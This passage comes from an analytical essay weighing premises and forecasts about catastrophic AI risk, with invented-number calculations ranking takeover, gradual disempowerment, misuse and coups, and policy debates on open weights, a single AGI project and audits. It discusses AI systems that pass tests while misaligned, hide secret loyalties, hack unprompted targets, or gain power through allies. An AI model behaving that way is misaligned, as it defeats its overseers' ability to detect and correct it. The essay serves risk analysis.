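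Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about resilience has a similar gap. In the follow-up essay, they point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed people for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use it too. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the same help against AI-assisted attacks, and they want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders better. But these measures require legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have hobbled the American state. They call its record on resilience underwhelming.

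In Dewar's terms, the premise is load-bearing and, by its defenders' own account, vulnerable. They respond that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. This advice is sensible, but predicting that society will cope requires some evidence that governments will follow it. Nielsen's story about the cultist and the virus starts from nearly the same description of government and reaches the opposite conclusion.

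### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

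Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the *AI 2027* group is about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't create it in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research.

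Both camps want more openness from AI companies and more expertise in government, and both oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. That last point weakens the argument about the paperclip robot, since a system could pass its early trials and still be unsafe. Safety would then depend more on control and resilience.

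Some of their shared forecasts now look wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were already solving major open problems in mathematics by autumn 2026.

### General AI as an empty construct

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence on which the scenarios rest. *The Myth of AGI* argues that this idea combines three mistakes. The first is to treat intelligence as something a machine could have in general, when people build machines to do particular things. The second is to credit machines with their own goals and a wish to survive. The third is to assume that superior calculation would bring almost unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

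The objection to generality is the weakest of the three. A forecaster can list specific abilities instead of using the word "general", as Carlsmith did with strategic planning and scientific research. The AI Futures Project defines one of its milestones as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People may disagree about when that happens, but the description is still meaningful. Misuse, coups and gradual disempowerment also don't require a general intelligence.

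The Hugging Face agents weaken Mueller's objection about machine goals, but not his doubts that machines would want to survive. His most useful objection is about power. A system that can design a factory still needs land, materials, and people or robots to build it, so a takeover story has to explain how the system gets them. *AI 2027* tries to explain this by describing an arms build-up and officials whom the AI persuades. Both steps depend on the premises about competition and government.

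### Whether the world changes slowly

The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied in 2023 started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. A 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity, tested how well that view predicts AI. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

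| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

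Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but both overestimated green technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Assuming slow change is therefore a good default in general, though it was a bad one for AI's test scores. The results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction fairly well, since software exceeded the forecasts and equipment that somebody had to build and pay for fell short of them.

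The tournament doesn't show which camp is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks.

Later forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders and *AI 2027* were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

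### The forecasts of November 2026

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought it had become too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

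All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still thinks that current models learn poorly and that this limits how useful they are at work (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

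Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubts that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They still agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

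These forecasts are about capability and don't settle either side's social premises. *AI as Normal Technology* says its argument would hold even if research sped up without limit, because AI would still have to pass through products and organisations before it changed much. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a passage that Asterisk quotes, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. Their critics can treat that development as evidence against their view. Faster progress would also leave institutions less time to adapt.

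But someone who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability could still be right that governments will regulate AI or that rivals will reach an agreement, and being right about mathematics doesn't show that states are weak or people passive. In the 2027 forecast, Lifland and colleagues also make a social assumption, which is that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

### Past technologies as a guide

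Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to follow the usual patterns, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies", since a new kind of thing can also have gradual effects at first.

AI can do some of the work of introducing AI, whereas a dynamo couldn't help redesign the factory around it. Suppose that half of a 40-year delay is design and engineering work, and the other half is spent waiting for old equipment to wear out, staff to retrain and laws to change. If AI does the design and engineering ten times faster, the delay falls to 22 years. To bring it down to a few years, AI would have to shorten the waiting as well, perhaps by making it easier to start new companies than to reform old ones.

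The result also depends on which technology people compare AI to. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts nuclear weapons, which caused an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not, partly because a country's own people bear most of the danger from its reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. But the harm from an AI system that copied itself across borders would not be confined to one country, and they treat that possibility separately as a speculative risk. Past technologies are a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast offices will change, but they are much weaker evidence about events with no precedent, such as a technology pursuing goals against its makers' wishes.

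### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Many critics say that attention to catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false arrests. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in June 2023. Before the British government's AI safety summit that November, more than 100 organisations complained in a joint letter that the summit's focus on extreme risks left out the people AI was already affecting.

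Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic threat, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

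This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about governments, because reading a few headlines differs from following years of news coverage, and a minister planning one summit has to leave some topics out. Lawmakers can still address both kinds of risk at once. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates software that screens job applicants and also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

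Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to change how much time people spend on catastrophe, but it would not change the probability of one.

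## How changing the premises changes the order of threats

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe still have to decide which kind to work on first. Their choice depends heavily on what they assume about machine goals, governments and public reaction. A small calculation can illustrate how much, though its numbers are invented and are not estimates.

### A worked example

Suppose the risk from each threat is the chance that a dangerous process starts, multiplied by the chance that nothing stops it afterwards.

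| Threat | Chance that it starts | Chance that nothing stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Misuse | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Coup | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Gradual disempowerment comes first in this baseline because it is the likeliest to start. Three changes of premise give different results.

If people respond well, the chance that nothing stops the process falls to 0.70 for a takeover, 0.10 for gradual disempowerment, 0.30 for misuse and 0.40 for a coup. It falls least for a takeover, which is fast and hidden, and most for gradual disempowerment, which gives people decades to react.

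If state capacity alone rises, the government screens orders for viral sequences properly, and misuse is half as likely to start. But a more capable state is also more attractive to plotters, so a coup is twice as likely to start.

If AI systems rarely develop lasting goals of their own, the chance that a takeover starts falls to 0.02.

| Threat | Baseline | People respond well | State capacity rises | AI rarely has lasting goals |
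|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Misuse | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Coup | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.315 | 0.246 |

AI takeover moves to first place if people respond well, and to last if AI rarely has lasting goals. When state capacity rises, the total risk hardly changes, but misuse and coups swap ranks. A government that looked only at the total would see no reason to move money from guarding laboratories to checking who commands the army's AI.

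The order of threats depends on how much a premise changes, as well as the direction of the change. If takeover has a probability of 0.07, gradual disempowerment ranks below it only if people would stop the process more than about three times in four. The history of protest makes that believable while employers still need workers, but much less believable once they don't.

The order also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Even in the baseline, anyone who considers a takeover twice as bad as gradual disempowerment should rank takeover first.

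### What the calculation leaves out

Most importantly, ranking the threats omits that one threat can cause or worsen another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that misuse can corrupt a system's training and so cause misalignment, and that competitive pressure can rush unsafe systems into use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI race that raises international tension until an authoritarian regime uses AI to hack an autonomous weapon.

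Coups and takeovers are especially closely linked. Plotters would want AI that hides its loyalties, passes inspections and is deployed in the army with few safeguards, and these conditions would also help a misaligned system. Such a system could also gain influence by helping ambitious people against their rivals, much as Cortés used local allies against the Aztecs. Suppose a successful coup raised the chance of a later takeover from 8 to 40 per cent. The overall chance of a takeover would then be about 9 per cent in the baseline and 10 per cent with the stronger state, even though the AI systems were the same in both.

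Koçak and colleagues found eight podcast guests who argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so all the danger comes from people misusing them. Others thought that misuse adds to the danger from autonomous systems. The July attack on Hugging Face fits the second view better, because people told the agents to hack but nobody told them to hack Hugging Face.

Measures that reduce the risk of an AI takeover can increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a system which reliably does what people want is less likely to seize power but more useful to someone who wants to seize it. Developers can use the same training methods to instil good or bad behaviour. An AI that lets its owners correct its goals also lets a new owner replace those goals. Reducing an AI's autonomy involves a similar trade-off, since a system with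 no lasting goals won't plan a takeover but won't resist a malicious user either.

Suppose that, in the baseline, better alignment halves the chance that a takeover starts but raises the chances that misuse and a coup start by 50% each. The risk from takeover becomes 0.04, from misuse 0.075 and from coups 0.045, so the total stays at 0.16. The trade-off is most serious where people can retrain the model, as its developers can. It is weaker for ordinary customers, because a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, although users often find ways around these refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and think some measures could reduce one danger without increasing the other.

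The calculation also assumes that changing one column leaves the other unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention can change which failures remain. If better policing stopped mainly the clumsy attackers, misuse might start half as often, but the remaining attackers would be harder to stop. If the chance that nothing stopped them rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the risk would fall to 0.035 instead of 0.025.

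Finally, the calculation gives each threat a single chance to occur. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that misuse or misalignment could cause a catastrophe long after the first AGI proved safe. A 5 per cent risk of misuse in each of three successive decades gives a combined risk of 14 per cent, almost as high as the baseline risk of gradual disempowerment. This is also an argument against racing, because the winner could still suffer any of these catastrophes afterwards.

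### Open or restricted weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, nearly matched the best American models and set off a dispute about whether Washington should restrict such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

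The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may not be able to see when one goes wrong. The companies concede that nobody can take weights back after releasing them.

Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that he had never called for a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop terrorists, who probably don't operate through legitimate American businesses. But he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

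Where misuse ranks among the threats therefore depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same AI. Both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in the answer, since many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services for open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Restricting weights may provide only a little time to prepare defences. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A few months would help with repairing software but would be too short to fit air filters in every school. Restriction would therefore help least in biology, where the case for it is strongest, unless it lasted for years or developers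 could remove the dangerous abilities before release.

Someone who fears coups more than misuse has a reason to favour open weights, because they make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself. Buterin's argument for spreading AI widely relies partly on this. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that open models are largely irrelevant to the risk of AI takeover, because they aren't capable enough to start improving themselves and most people who download them lack the computing power to try. danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, would stop work on the most advanced AI and leave open weights alone. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development.

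*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) takes a third position, that America should build safer open models because the world will otherwise rely on Chinese ones. This could make ordinary use safer, but it would do less to stop Nielsen's cultist, who could choose the least guarded model available or strip the safeguards from a better one.

### One leading project or several

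Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs the consequences of merging the West's leading AI developers into one project, as some have proposed. Western developers would no longer race one another. The merged project could pool its computing power and extend its lead over China, leaving more time to pause at a dangerous stage. It would also have fewer systems to protect from theft.

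Each of these benefits is uncertain. China might merge its own developers in response, and a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals look for faults in one another's products and try to seem more responsible. Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. They tentatively oppose merging for this reason, but call the overall effect very unclear.

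Supporters of a merger can answer that every extra project is another chance for a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a takeover, the total would be nearly 10 per cent. But the projects would probably use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so the four extra ones might add much less danger than this calculation suggests.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends mainly on whether checks on the single project would survive once it became powerful. In the baseline, a merger that doubled the risk of a coup from 0.03 to 0.06 would have to cut the risk of takeover by more than 37.5 per cent to be worthwhile. If a coup were only a tenth as bad as a takeover, a cut of about 4 per cent would be enough. People who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about the merger because they differ on how bad a human dictatorship would be.

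Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. That possibility strengthens the case for a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, under an agreement with an end date. But the end date protects people only if someone outside the project can still enforce it.

### Keeping AI scarce or preparing for its spread

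Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading. Resilience means limiting the damage after it has spread. A government can do both, but its money and attention are limited, and some restrictions also keep the technology from defenders.

Amodei is a leading advocate of chip restrictions. In the statement for Anthropic, he argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake America and that the United States should not sell it advanced ones. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first.

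The order of threats depends mainly on whether governments can keep the technology scarce for long enough to matter. Amodei himself calls chip smuggling rampant. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so export controls work only if they apply at the right points. Chips are easier to control than weights because a factory has to make each chip, while anyone who has the weights can copy them.

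An American order of June 2026 shows how restricting AI models can hinder defence. The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at particular AI models, which were Anthropic's. The company replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Within days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders urged the government to reverse the order. If Anthropic was right, the order took a tool from careful users while leaving attackers with alternatives. A restriction would be easier to justify if only one company had the capability.

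Forethought has also published a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research itself, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. This would reduce the conflict between restriction and resilience. Its author isn't sure it is technically possible, and it may be hard to stop a model that is good at general programming from also being good at AI research.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

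Early action can waste money on a danger that never appears, and waiting can leave people too little time. Suppose that acting now costs 1 and certainly prevents a disaster that would cost 100, and that the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real. If people wait and a warning comes in time, they can still prevent the disaster for 1. If q is the chance of a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting is

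0.05 × [q + 100 × (1 − q)].

Waiting has a lower expected loss than acting only if q is above about 81 per cent. If the danger had just a 1 per cent chance of being real, the expected loss from waiting would be no higher than from acting at any value of q.

The order of the threats therefore depends on whether people would get a clear warning while they could still respond. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that they probably would if disempowerment were gradual. They would understand the problem better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. With a takeover or a coup, the evidence might become clear only when powerful systems or people were already fighting any response. This difference, like Davidson's ranking of the threats, supports working on takeovers and coups now. Kulveit and colleagues can object that a slow process may weaken the people who would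 need to respond.

Scott Alexander, writing about Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, says that reacting to events won't be enough, because they may move too fast and a government can't choose sensible rules without knowing what outcome it wants. But he also considers delay risky, because a world that waits for advanced AI is still exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He thinks these risks allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

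Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing how often important new abilities reach the public with how long it takes to assess them and respond. If new abilities arrive every six months and a response takes two years, governments can't deal with each one as it comes. They would need rules that already cover abilities nobody has seen yet, or a way to delay release.

Forethought's proposed convention is a compromise. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds of ability, the United States would pause the most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This avoids an early pause that might prove unnecessary, but it depends on somebody noticing that AI has crossed a threshold. A month is also short. The talks behind the 1987 missile treaty began in 1981, so governments would need drafts ready beforehand. The approach suits takeover and misuse better than gradual disempowerment,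 which may never reach an obvious threshold.

### Measures that survive a change of premise

Hadshar and Davidson recommend looking for measures that help whether there is one AGI project or several. The same test works for the other premises, and the next table applies it to three policies, again with invented effects. In this example, independent audits for hidden goals and secret loyalties cut the risks of takeover and coup by a quarter. Better biological defences halve the risk of misuse. A single project halves the risk of takeover but doubles the risk of a coup. Each entry is the change in the summed risk, in percentage points.

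| Premises | Audits | Biological defences | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.75 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| People respond well | −2.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| State capacity rises | −3.5 | −1.25 | +2.0 |
| AI rarely has lasting goals | −1.15 | −2.5 | +2.2 |

Audits and biological defences help in every row of the table, while a single project does harm in two. Audits remain useful even if AI systems never develop goals of their own, because a person could still plant a secret loyalty in them. But the table's entries for audits depend on the auditors being honest and competent. A captured government could use audits to find and remove the models that would refuse its orders, so audits need several inspectors who don't all answer to the same official. They also need to be binding on every serious competitor, or only the careful companies will be delayed.

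The value of biological defences depends least on any theory about AI. Clean air and early warning would help against natural outbreaks and against an engineered virus, whether a cultist or an AI released it. They do little to prevent coups, and they need a government willing to pay for them before an epidemic.

Protecting weights from theft and tampering helps against misuse, foreign rivals and outsiders who want to plant a loyalty in the model. It helps much less against a company's own leaders, and secrecy could even help them. If open models catch up within months, preventing theft also becomes much less valuable unless it is part of a wider effort to slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

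Openness about what AI systems can do helps governments and the public notice all four threats. But in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, rivals can take more risks when they know one another's strength. Companies can avoid some of this danger by publishing accident reports and safety methods, which reveal less about who is ahead.

None of these measures does much to stop gradual disempowerment, the largest risk in three of the four cases, although openness would help people notice it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that people keep decision rights, the ability to work without the AI, and practical ways to take back authority. A hospital could, for example, regularly run a ward without its AI and keep enough trained staff to do so. This is useful under most premises because it would also help after a cyberattack or a failed takeover attempt. But trained staff cost money every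 year, so if competition is as harsh as Kulveit and colleagues expect, hospitals would keep them only if a rule required all hospitals to do so.

Using several measures helps less if they share a weakness. Three independent checks that each miss a fifth of dangerous systems would together miss fewer than one in a hundred. If all three relied on the same AI model and had the same blind spot, they could still miss a fifth.
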